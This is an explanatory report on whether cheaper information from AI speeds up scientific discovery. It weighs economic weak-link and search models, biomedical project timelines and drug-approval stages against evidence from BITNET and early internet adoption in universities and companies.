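# Does cheaper information speed up discovery? Evidence on AI, simulation and experimental bottlenecks

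## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Scientific research requires information, materials, instruments, skilled labor and time. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the information much cheaper. Software can search a literature, suggest an explanation, write an analysis program or predict a protein's shape for a small fraction of what it costs to have people do the same work. How much this speeds up discovery depends on what else a project needs.

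In drug design, for example, a model might take a few hours to propose a molecule that should block a protein involved in a lung disease. A chemist still has to make the molecule, researchers have to test it in animals and then in patients for months or years, and a regulator has to review the results before allowing its sale. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a London company founded in 2021 to design medicines with AI, has software that can find unknown binding sites on a protein in seconds, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. When the company announced $5 billion of new funding in November 2026, its first drug programmes had not yet reached clinical trials.

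An *information shock* is an event that suddenly makes it easier or less expensive for researchers to get, share or predict information. Examples from before AI include the arrival of a computer network at a university and the opening of a scientific database to everyone. Such events made one part of research easier and left the rest as it was, so they offer some evidence about what AI may do.

### The steps of a research project

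DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, outlines the steps of the scientific workflow, from reading to publication, and asks which would still hold science back if machine reasoning became abundant. The table below adapts these steps to the drug example and adds official approval.

| Step | In the drug example | What cheaper information can speed up |
|---|---|---|
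| Reading | Which proteins matter in this disease? | Nearly all of it |
| Hypothesis | Blocking this protein will slow the disease | Proposing it, though not confirming it |
| Design | Which molecule to make, which tests to run | Most of it, where past data exist to learn from |
| Simulation | Predicted binding and side effects | All of it, up to the limits of computing power |
| Experiment | Making the molecule; tests in cells, animals and people | The choice of tests and, with robots, some of the handling |
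| Analysis | Did treated patients do better? | Nearly all of it, once the data exist |
| Approval | Permission to start trials, and later to sell | Preparing the application |
| Publication | Papers and trial reports | The writing, and part of the checking |

Real projects move back and forth between the steps on this list. A failed experiment may send the team back to the design or to the literature. In pure mathematics the whole process can run on a computer, so it is a useful comparison for the other fields.

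Information can also save physical work without making any of it faster. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, reduce the workflow to four stages (question, idea, design and test) and write scientific productivity as the product of the productivity of each:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here γ is the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. A team needs 1/γ tests on average to get one success. If a better model raises γ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the average number of tests needed falls from 100 to 10, even though δ stays the same.

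The saving is real only if the test measures the outcome that matters. Agrawal and colleagues assume for simplicity that a test shows conclusively whether a candidate works. In medicine it often does not, because a molecule can bind tightly to its target protein and still do nothing for the patient. *Predictive validity* means how closely the result of a test or model tracks the outcome that matters. A model trained on a test with low predictive validity will get very good at picking candidates that pass the test, but those candidates may not produce that outcome.

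### How a drug reaches patients

Drug development begins with a *target*, a biological feature, such as a protein, that researchers hope to act on. They look for a *hit*, a compound that seems to affect the target in first tests. The University of Virginia's *Drug Discovery* describes how they refine promising hits into *leads*, which act more strongly and behave more like medicines, and then improve the leads further. Laboratories often search for hits by *screening*, which means testing a large collection of compounds one after another, now with robots. Thousands of compounds may be candidates at this stage, but only a few deserve further study, according to *Step 1*, a patient guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

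*Preclinical* work comes next. Researchers test the compound in the laboratory and in animals to establish how the body absorbs and eliminates it, what dose might work and what harm it does. The developer then applies for permission to test it in people. The FDA has 30 days to answer and can block the trial with a "clinical hold", though it rarely does.

Human trials usually run in three phases, which the FDA's *Step 3* sets out:

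- **Phase I** gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much of it the body tolerates.
- **Phase II** gives it to as many as several hundred patients. It adds to the safety data and helps researchers design the next trial, but it is too small to show whether the drug is beneficial.
- **Phase III** enrols 300 to 3,000 patients, and here researchers try to demonstrate a benefit. Rarer side effects also come to light.

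A Phase I trial takes several months, and a Phase III trial can take four years. Most drugs that enter Phase I never complete all the phases. After the trials, the developer files for approval, and FDA reviewers examine all the data before deciding whether to approve the drug. Monitoring continues once the drug is on sale.

AI design tools are used mostly in the stages between identifying a target and producing an improved lead. The later stages, beginning with animal tests, require living subjects.

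### Two expectations

Many people who build AI think that what holds science back is a shortage of good ideas and of the intelligence to pursue them, and they expect cheap information to relieve it. Agrawal and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the founder of Isomorphic Labs and head of Google DeepMind, who thinks the ten years it takes to design a drug might shrink to months or even weeks. Both men raise money on such prospects, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. That is a reason to discount the forecasts somewhat, but it does not refute the argument behind them.

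Drug companies make a narrower version of the claim. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), leading scientists at some of the largest firms say that AI has cut the time they need to produce new molecules and bring them to a first human trial by up to half.

The rival expectation is that the queue moves to the next step. A *bottleneck*, or weak link, is a necessary step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares this to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. AI supplies the faster car, but the drug must still pass through the booth, which is the test of whether it works in the body. DeBardeleben gives a hypothetical example from materials science, in which software agents generate 10,000 candidate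 compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment. Simulations reduce these to forty and the programme picks six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two.

DeBardeleben anticipates the objection that choosing the six and interpreting the two are also reasoning, so capable AI should make those steps easier as well. He answers that some tasks depend on things inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk on behalf of the public.

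The two views are partly compatible. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by a biotech investor for Century of Bio, agrees that the rising cost of clinical development is the main reason new drugs have become so expensive to find, but still predicts that AI will help to make more and better medicines. Both claims can be true if better information improves drug candidates as well as increasing their number. If four-year trials succeed twice as often, each one produces as many successes on average as two did before. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether cheap information changes only the number of candidates that reach the scarce step, or also the share that pass.

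### What might be the limit

Physical experiment is the most obvious candidate for the bottleneck. Accelerators have finite beam time, laboratories can make only so many materials, and a disease that progresses over years will not show the effect of a treatment in a week. A company can ease some of these limits by buying more instruments and running more trials in parallel, but the time that a cell culture or a patient needs is harder to shorten.

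Another candidate is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that we know more than we can tell. An experienced scientist may notice that an instrument is behaving oddly or that a specimen is not typical, yet be unable to say how. Agrawal and colleagues think this helps to explain the disappointments of early AI, which relied on programmers to write knowledge down as rules. They are less sure that it stops systems that learn from examples, because a trained network may absorb knowledge that nobody can state. Such systems still need examples, however, and much of the manual work in a laboratory leaves no record to learn from.

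The third is regulation. Officials must permit a trial before it begins and a drug before it goes on sale, and they set the standard of proof. These rules can change, unlike the biology of a disease. For many years, the FDA asked by default for two well-controlled trials. A June 2026 draft allows one such trial plus confirmatory evidence in more circumstances, according to a note by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026). The draft does not change the legal standard for approval, and a single trial may still leave safety questions that call for another.

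These limits are easy to confuse. The law requires a Phase III trial, but even without that law, a company would need a similar experiment to find out whether its drug worked. When someone blames regulation for a delay of several years, part of that delay might remain even if permission were instant.

### Four things that "faster" can mean

Studies of research measure different outcomes, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others.

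Papers are the easiest research output to count. Easier writing alone can increase their number, so a rise in papers is weak evidence of a rise in discovery.

*Throughput* is the number of projects that finish in a year, and *duration* is how long one project takes from start to finish. Suppose a company starts ten drug projects a year, each of which takes two years of design and eight years of testing. Ignoring failures, it finishes ten a year. If AI cuts the design time to almost nothing, each project takes about eight years. The company finishes more projects for a short time, then returns to ten a year because it still starts only ten. If it instead keeps the two-year design time but starts twenty projects a year, and finds the laboratories and patients to test them all, throughput doubles after ten years, when the first additional projects finish.

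Results also differ in quality. A better drug helps patients more, and a better theory explains more. Quality has no natural unit, so researchers use substitutes such as citations, patents or approvals, each with its own distortions. Quality also affects *research productivity*, which means useful new results per researcher or per unit of research spending. A field that doubles both its budget and its useful results has not become more productive per unit of spending.

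### How to tell whether information made the difference

A rise in scientific output after an information shock may have other causes. The ideal test would hand out the new information by lottery. Since governments and universities rarely do that, economists look for a *natural experiment*, an event that changed conditions for some researchers but not others, for reasons unrelated to their work. Suppose a computer network reaches some universities before others because of where the cables happen to run. The figures here are invented and show papers per department per year.

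| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected departments | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Unconnected departments | 8 | 11 | +3 |

The connected departments gained six papers, but the other departments gained three over the same period. The connected departments' five-paper lead afterwards also overstates the effect, because they started two papers ahead. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the other group's gain from the connected group's gain, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 papers.

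The answer depends on the assumption that the connected departments would also have gained three papers without the network. That assumption fails if the planners chose departments whose output was already rising. The result also depends on whether growth is compared in papers or in percentages. Three extra papers on an expected 13 is a gain of 23%. If the connected departments would instead have grown by the same percentage as the others, they would have reached 13.75 papers, and the gain is only 16%.

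The method is also weak for estimating the effect on science as a whole, because it measures only the difference between connected and unconnected scientists. If connected scientists share what they learn with unconnected colleagues, both groups improve and the estimate is too small. If they only win grants and journal space that would have gone to the others, the estimate is positive even though science as a whole gains nothing.

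### Takeoff speed

Such estimates also matter for forecasts of *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater capability and economic effect. Much of the research that improves capability, meaning what AI systems can do, takes place on computers. But the economy includes hospitals, farms and building sites, where a better idea has to be carried out physically and often needs a permit. Capability could therefore grow quickly while economic effects arrive slowly, at least for a time.

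Economists disagree widely about the economic part. Agrawal and colleagues would consider a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year enough to be transformational. It would cut the economy's doubling time from 35 years to about 18. Charles Jones, a growth economist, has considered a rate of 10% as a thought experiment, at which output would double in a little over seven years, though he is more cautious in his later models. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add no more than 0.9% to output in total over ten years. He leaves out any change that AI might make to science itself, because he thinks large advances of that sort are unlikely within the decade.

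## What economic models predict when only part of research gets cheaper

Several other economists have modelled the effect of AI on science directly. They divide research into tasks that AI makes nearly free and tasks that cost as much as before, then estimate how much output rises. Their estimates range from almost no increase to more than a hundredfold. Much of the difference comes from a single number, which measures how well one kind of research work can replace another.

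### The weak-link formula

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ is very high, a laboratory that is short of experiments can make progress by reading and calculating more. If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra reading without extra experiments is wasted. Whenever σ is below 1, every input is essential and the scarce one limits output.

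Suppose a laboratory's output Y depends on its information work I (reading, design, analysis) and on everything else, E. If σ stays constant whatever the amounts of the two inputs, the relationship is

Y^(−r) = a × I^(−r) + b × E^(−r), with r = (1 − σ)/σ

where a and b are weights. With σ below 1, r is positive, so I^(−r) shrinks as I grows. Now let AI supply unlimited information work at no cost. The first term on the right falls to zero, which leaves Y^(−r) = b × E^(−r). Output has risen, but it is still finite and depends only on E.

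Nobody can observe the weight b directly. But if the laboratory was spending its money well beforehand, so that an extra dollar bought the same progress wherever it went, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that input's share of the budget. Call the information share s. Then b × E^(−r) made up 1 − s of the old total, and

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive this formula for the economy as a whole. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and at σ = 0.5 free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, the value they use for their main results, output rises by less than a fifth.

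Information work makes up a far larger share of research than of the economy as a whole. The table assumes that it takes two-thirds of a laboratory's budget (s = 2/3) and that AI makes all of it free.

| σ | Gain with all other inputs fixed | Gain if the freed money pays for more of the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | none | 3 times |
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 9 times |
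| 0.75 | 27 times | 81 times |

If σ is 1 or higher, the gain has no limit. Two people who agree on how much of research is information work can still differ by a factor of nearly twenty in their estimates of the gain from making it free, if one believes σ is 0.25 and the other 0.75.

At the middle value, σ = 0.5, the weak-link formula reduces to 1/(1 − s), where s is a share of cost. *Amdahl's law* in computer science gives the same expression for a share of running time. If the part of a program that takes a fraction p of the running time becomes k times faster, the program takes (1 − p) + p/k of its old time, so the total speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p). But Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, while the weak-link formula describes how much a laboratory produces in a year.

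### Where the freed money goes

The middle column of the table assumes that every input except information stays fixed, so the people who used to read papers and write code do not move to lab work, and the money for their salaries is not spent on equipment. A real laboratory would redirect at least some of that money. If it can redirect all of it, spending on the remaining tasks rises from 1 − s of the budget to the whole budget, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). With s = 2/3, that is another factor of three, as the last column shows.

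In the top row, where proportions are fixed, free information by itself adds nothing because the laboratory already had all the information its experiments could use. The whole gain comes from running three times as many experiments.

How much of this is available depends on what money can buy. A laboratory can spend an analyst's salary on a technician instead, but it can't buy more patients with a rare disease. And if every laboratory in a field tries to hire technicians at once, technicians' wages will rise and each budget will pay for fewer of them. The two columns are best read as lower and upper figures.

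In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research team that can reallocate its whole budget at unchanged prices. He treats research as a range of tasks, some done by machines and others by people. In his model, AI can improve by making machines better at the tasks they already do or by letting them take over tasks from people. His main examples use σ = 0.5.

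Better machines alone would speed up progress only moderately. About a third of research and development spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If all of that became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Jones's formula gives most of this gain from finite improvements, with machines ten times better yielding about 1.7 times the progress and machines a hundred times better about 2.0 times. But much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI accounts for half of that spending, infinitely productive AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

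Taking over human tasks matters much more. If AI did a quarter of what human researchers now do, and machines were infinitely good at everything they did, progress would be four times as fast. If AI did nine-tenths, it would be 225 times as fast. The second figure is an extreme upper bound, because it requires every microscope and particle accelerator to be infinitely productive as well. Jones also calculates what a tenfold acceleration would require. With σ at 0.5, AI would have to take over at least about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it was. If it took over 60%, machines would need to be roughly 100 times more productive than now, and if it took over 80%, roughly 10 times.

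These results depend heavily on σ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones relies on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But they estimated it from differences in the people who worked on each project, not the machines. Whether software and experiments combine in the same way as team members is an open question.

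He also points out that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point with transistors. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Such examples are good evidence that σ is below 1, but poor evidence of how far below. If arithmetic had been only 5% of the cost of economics, making it free would have raised output by about 23% even at σ = 0.75, which is too little to count as an explosion.

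The share s also changes as AI improves. The economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth, such as many services, tend to expand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) combine this observation with automation and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As analysis gets cheaper, it takes up a smaller share of a laboratory's budget, so each further improvement in it saves less.

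Their model also covers the production of ideas over many years. Machines do a fraction β of the research tasks, scientists do the rest, and σ is again below 1. As machines become abundant, the flow of ideas comes to depend on the scientists. But automation also concentrates the scientists on fewer tasks. When β rises from 80% to 90%, the human tasks halve and twice as many people can work on each. At σ = 0.5 this quadruples the scientists' effective contribution. In the long run, Aghion and colleagues find, the stock of ideas grows at the rate

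g(A) = (g(C) + g(S)) / (1 − φ)

Here g(S) is the growth in the number of scientists, g(C) is the boost from continuing automation, and φ describes how past discoveries affect the ease of making new ones. The boost lasts only while automation keeps removing a steady fraction of the remaining tasks. If automation stops permanently at 95% of tasks, output settles at a higher level, but growth falls back to the rate the number of scientists can support.

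The term φ also gives a reason to expect AI's first effects to be its largest. When φ is below 1, a burst of progress makes the same percentage growth harder to achieve the next time. Benjamin Jones points to evidence that φ is below 1 both for the economy and for the long run of improvements in computer chips.

### The calendar of a biomedical project

Money can move between tasks, but waiting time cannot. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, therefore work with months instead of costs. They divide biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and class only one of them, carrying out the experiment, as physical. The time a project takes is then

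total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + non-compressible time

The example project lasts 36 months, about as long as a doctorate. It consists of 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Three of the 12 months are spent waiting for biological processes that nothing can shorten, such as the growth of cells or tumours.

| Scenario | Cognitive work | Experiments | Total |
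|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Both twice as fast | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Only experiments faster (25 times) | 24 | 3.4 | 27.4 |
| Only cognitive work faster (100 times) | 0.2 | 12 | 12.2 |
| Both faster (100 and 25 times) | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

If thinking takes almost no time, the project runs three times as fast, which is the limit under Amdahl's law when two-thirds of the original time becomes negligible. A much larger speedup requires robots. With both faster thinking and robots, the project runs ten times as fast, and the three months of waiting make up 83% of the time that remains.

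Hebenstreit and colleagues based their acceleration factors on 20 reported speed-ups, which they found in 16 publications through a literature search up to March 2025. The speed-ups formed two clusters. The researchers used the cluster below 3 to set a factor of 2 for what current AI could do across a whole project. The other cluster was above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones, and they used it to set factors of 25 and 100, respectively, for highly capable future systems. One of the high cognitive figures comes from a program that wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that human editors said took them 10 to 40 hours. One of the high physical figures comes from a mobile robot that carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, when a person would need about half a day for each.

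Each of these figures is a best case for one narrow task and may not hold for a whole project. The robot's speedup came from handling 16 samples in parallel and working around the clock, while the reactions themselves went no faster. A project with hundreds of independent experiments would therefore get the full speedup, but the gain would be much smaller if each experiment depended on the result of the last.

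The classification of tasks is also generous, because it counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive work, which becomes 100 times faster in the best scenario. Yet Hebenstreit and colleagues cite 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and an average of 199 days between a preprint and its publication in a journal. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Most of that time is spent waiting, which faster reading does little to shorten. If just 6 of the 24 cognitive months were this kind of waiting and did not get shorter, the best case would be about 9.5 months instead of 3.6.

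To test the factors, the team surveyed eight researchers who had led or coordinated studies in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Their projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of that time spent on cognitive tasks, close to the two-thirds in the example. The team asked them to imagine future AI with advanced reasoning and close links to robotics, and to judge whether speed-ups of about 100 and 25 times were plausible for each task in their own project.

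All seven respondents who answered the question on experiment design thought the factor too high, as did seven of eight for carrying out experiments and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the factor plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for preparing manuscripts and three of eight for publication. Some explained their doubts. One said that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals" takes a definite time, and another had needed to wait three months to see the effect of an intervention. Others mentioned the difficulty of connecting different systems, and a cost so high that researchers would need great trust in the results. All eight also rated the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

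Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that eight people are too few to give a reliable estimate. Some of the respondents' doubts concern steps that better software does not shorten, such as drawing blood from 200 volunteers or following them for three months. But their doubts about hypotheses and experiment design are judgements about what AI will be able to do, and AI has improved considerably since the survey.

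### When better prediction saves experiments

In their calculation, Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately ignored the possibility that simulation might replace some experiments, or that AI might choose experiments well enough for a project to need fewer. Either would undercut the weak-link results, in which better information leaves the productivity of each experiment unchanged.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl have built several models around the second possibility. The formula in their *AI in Science* multiplies its inputs, so doubling γ, the chance that a design passes its test, doubles output however scarce the tests are. This gives it an elasticity of exactly 1, so it has no weak link of the earlier kind. The gains are still limited, because γ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Perfect prediction could raise output a hundredfold at a stage where one candidate in a hundred passes, but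 could only double it where half already pass.

Their earlier search models describe where the gain in γ comes from. In *Superhuman science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), an innovator faces a vast number of possible combinations, such as molecules, of which very few work. A predictive model ranks them by their chance of success, and the innovator tests from the top of the list down as long as the expected value of a test covers its cost. With a better model, the candidates at the top are more likely to succeed and most of the others are less likely to.

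Whether this leads to more or fewer experiments depends on how many successes the innovator can use. In an invented example, a success is worth ten times the cost of a test. The old model identifies five molecules with a 20% chance of success each, the new model identifies ten with a 60% chance each, and no other molecule on either list is worth testing.

If every success has its own value, as with drugs that suit different patients, the innovator tests every candidate whose expected value covers the cost of testing it. Better prediction then doubles the demand for experiments, from five tests to ten, and raises the expected number of successes from one to six. Demand grows even though the average number of tests per success falls from five to fewer than two.

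Suppose the innovator needs only one success and must start all the tests at once. An extra test then helps only if the others fail. With the old model, the innovator runs four tests and has a 59% chance of at least one success. With the new model, two tests give an 84% chance and a third would add less than it costs, so prediction replaces half of the experiments. Agrawal and colleagues show that when tests are expensive, a better model can instead make more of them worth running, even when only one success is needed. The net value of the search rises in both cases.

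Economists call prediction a *complement* to experiment when it raises the demand for experiments and a *substitute* when it lowers it. Judging by the search models, prediction will be a complement where tests are expensive and every success is useful, and more of a substitute where tests are cheap and the search ends with the first success. Substitution is complete when a calculation is so reliable that people accept it in place of the measurement. The task then moves from the scarce group to the free one, which increases s in the weak-link formula.

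Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, compare tests that run in parallel with tests that run one after another. Sequential testing wastes fewer tests because the search stops at the first success. With the new model in the example, an innovator who tests one molecule at a time needs 1.7 tests on average. But if each test takes years, sequential testing is too slow, and the innovator has to run several tests at once. Laboratories therefore tend to run slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. Better prediction may make it profitable to invest in faster tests and switch to running them in sequence. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this may not happen without public funding, since the benefits spread well beyond the laboratory that pays. Without enough testing capacity, much of the gain from better predictions could be lost.

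Experiments also produce the data used to train predictive models. A laboratory that tests only the candidates its model ranks highest will learn little about the others, so some tests may be worth running even though they will probably fail. In that respect, prediction increases the need for experiments even where it reduces the number required for each discovery.

The search models, like the product formula, assume that a test correctly shows whether a candidate works, so they may overstate the gain where predictive validity is low.

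### Measuring which view is right

The weak-link and search models predict different observable outcomes. The table lists what each model predicts will happen after information becomes cheaper in a field where the number of experiments is limited.

| Observation | If information only adds candidates | If information also improves the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates proposed | Rise | Rise or fall |
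| Share that pass the scarce test | Stays the same | Rises |
| Experiments per discovery | Stay the same | Fall |
| Discoveries per year | Hardly change | Rise |

The table omits the length of the queue for experiments because it is a poor way to distinguish the two cases. The queue grows when useless candidates pile up, but also when better candidates make more tests worth running. The share of candidates that pass is the most informative figure, as long as passing is measured by the outcome that matters. In drug development, that outcome is benefit to patients, and data on it arrive years after the prediction.

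Three other quantities determine the size of the effect. The first is the share of money and time spent on information work, which laboratories could easily record. The second is the pass rate before AI arrives, which caps what better selection can add. The third is σ, which Benjamin Jones proposes to measure by breaking a research project into its component tasks, varying how much AI or human effort goes into each, and observing how the final result changes. He suggests starting with PaperBench, a benchmark that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system he cites, from 2025, completed 21% of them. That figure is now old, but the same breakdown would show which tasks still delay the rest.

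The answers will differ between fields because the quality of prediction differs. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between AI and older methods of analysis, published up to early 2025. AI was on average about 600 times cheaper to run than scientific computing, such as simulations of the atmosphere or of molecules, and since 2020 it has also performed better in more than half of those comparisons. AI usually performed better than ordinary statistics but needed about ten times as much computation. It was both better and cheaper in 38% of comparisons in the Earth and space sciences, but in only 8% in the life sciences. The study compares calculations with each other, so it does not show how often a prediction can replace a laboratory test. It does suggest that a saving in one field is weak evidence for a similar saving in another.

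## Natural experiments: computer networks and open databases

The models above depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, especially σ. Past information shocks provide a partial test of the models' predictions. The best-studied cases are BITNET, a network that brought e-mail to American universities in the 1980s, and Landsat, a series of satellites that has photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. More recently, large genetic studies have given drug companies free lists of genes that might be worth targeting.

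### E-mail reaches the universities

BITNET started in May 1981 with a connection between the City University of New York and Yale. Its members could send e-mail, exchange files and join mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics, including organic chemistry. By 1991 it linked about 1,400 organisations (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger 2022, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*). The network gave scientists no new instruments or technicians, so it comes close to changing only their access to information. The directors of university computing centres, rather than the scientists, decided when to join, which makes it less likely that universities joined because their research was already improving rapidly.

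In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied how the BITNET computer network affected collaboration in electrical engineering. They took the 270 American universities that published in seven leading journals between 1981 and 1991 and formed every possible pair, 36,315 in all. For each pair and each year, they recorded whether researchers at the two universities had published together. In a typical year, about one pair in 750 had. They used difference-in-differences to compare pairs in which both universities had joined BITNET with pairs in which at least one had not.

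Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, they became about 50% more likely to collaborate in a given year, or about 40% more likely after Agrawal and Goldfarb allowed for changes in research spending, doctorates, postdoctoral researchers and single-author papers. Two checks support the view that the network was responsible. Collaboration did not rise when only one university joined, which would not have let their researchers e-mail each other, and it did not rise in the years before both had joined. It began to increase a year after both had joined and grew substantially in the second and third years. Some doubt remains because scientists who already planned to work together may have pressed their universities to connect.

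The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb ranked the universities by their earlier funding from the National Science Foundation and split them into three equal groups. Pairs of a top university and a middle one became 133% more likely to collaborate, while pairs of two top universities showed no significant change. The effect was also largest for top and middle universities in the same area, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in Boston. Collaborators need to meet as well as exchange e-mail, so nearby pairs could benefit more even though e-mail saves the most trouble over long distances.

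Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network allowed a division of labour. A leading university might own the lasers and robots and win the grants, while colleagues at a less wealthy university nearby analysed the data sent to them over the network. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, cheaper communication partly relieved the shortage of other inputs, because it let universities make fuller use of skilled people and equipment. In the weak-link formula, that would raise E as well as I.

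As they point out, their study cannot show whether electrical engineering advanced faster. It has no data on what the research cost, and the seven journals published a limited number of papers, 1,989 in 1981 and 1,401 in 1991. Middle-tier universities published more in these journals after joining BITNET, but when the total does not grow, extra papers from one group displace papers from others.

### Did scientists publish more?

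Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, measured output more directly because they followed individuals. Their sample was 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions, with publication records from 1969 to 1993. On average, the scientists did not publish significantly more papers, publish in significantly better journals or gain significantly more new co-authors after their institution joined BITNET. The results were the same after an institution adopted an internet domain name.

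BITNET's estimated effects differed between universities. The table breaks down the average by the rank of the scientist's employer. Journal quality here means impact factor, which reflects how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

| Rank of university | Papers per year | Journal quality | New co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | No gain found | +11% | No gain found |
| 26 to 50 | +17% | No gain found | +13% |
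| Below 50 | +6% | No gain found | About +7%, just short of significance |

The effect of BITNET also varied by career stage and gender. Scientists who had earned their doctorates 9 to 14 years earlier published about 16% more papers once their institution had BITNET. Those in the first four years after their doctorates published no more than before, but in journals with an impact factor 11% higher. Women published 13% more papers, and the effect for men was significantly smaller. Ding and colleagues think that e-mail helped most where people had few colleagues nearby or found it hard to travel or move.

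Some of these subgroup results may be due to chance. Ten groups, two technologies and three outcomes make 60 estimates, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant even if the networks had no effect. The gain at middle-ranked universities is the most believable, because Agrawal and Goldfarb found a similar pattern in another field with different data.

A weak-link model would predict this lack of an average gain, since life scientists depend on experiments for most of their results. But there would also be no gain if early e-mail was not very useful to them. The result is therefore consistent with a low σ but is not strong evidence for it.

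### New teams and less-cited patents

Patents measure output closer to practical invention. Wernsdorf and colleagues counted university patents by inventors living within 15 miles of each American university that joined BITNET between 1981 and 1990. They compared the change around universities that had joined with the change around those that would join later. Connection raised the number of university patents by 0.3 a year per 100,000 residents, about a third of the average around connected universities after they joined. However, many universities held hardly any patents, and the estimated increase is about 11% in a statistical model better suited to such data.

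Teams accounted for most of the increase, particularly teams with at least one new member. All of the increase came from patents that cited scientific papers, either directly or through another patent. Universities in thinly populated areas gained far more than those in cities, where inventors presumably had other ways to find a partner. Universities that had patented more than most before BITNET saw most of the benefit, so the network may have worked best at universities that already had some capacity to invent.

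Wernsdorf and colleagues found that the average patent received about 13% fewer citations after universities connected to the network. Total citations still rose, so the additional patents had some value, but probably less than the ones universities would have produced anyway. Counting only patents would therefore overstate the gain.

As a check, the team looked at company inventors with no link to a university, who could not use BITNET. If a local boom had caused the rise in university patents, company patents should have risen too. The estimated effect on company patents was less than 1% of their usual number, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the one for universities. The check is therefore only weak evidence against a local boom.

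### Companies go online

The arrival of the commercial internet in the mid-1990s abruptly changed companies' access to information. In *From wires to partners*, Forman and van Zeebroeck (2011) studied large American manufacturers that did research at several sites, and asked whether going online changed who invented with whom between 1992 and 1998. They defined going online as having basic internet access or an internal network.

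When two sites of the same company were both online, the chance that their researchers would apply for a joint patent in a given year rose by 1.69 percentage points, a 23% increase on the average of 7.35%. As with BITNET, there was no effect when only one of the two sites was online. Forman and van Zeebroeck also found the effect when they used state telephone regulation and the location of connections to an older military and academic network to predict which sites would go online. Neither of these should affect patenting directly.

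They then looked at inventors who had less need of e-mail. Neither single-site teams nor people who invented alone became more likely to patent after going online. Single-site teams already patented in 71% of years, so measuring only whether they patented in a given year might miss an improvement, but the number of patents did not increase either.

The internet made it easier for companies' researchers to work with distant colleagues, and it gave everyone easier access to shared resources such as journals and databases. If access to these resources had mattered much, lone inventors should have patented more too. Forman and van Zeebroeck conclude that the internet made teams easier to coordinate, and they find little evidence that access to shared resources made researchers more productive.

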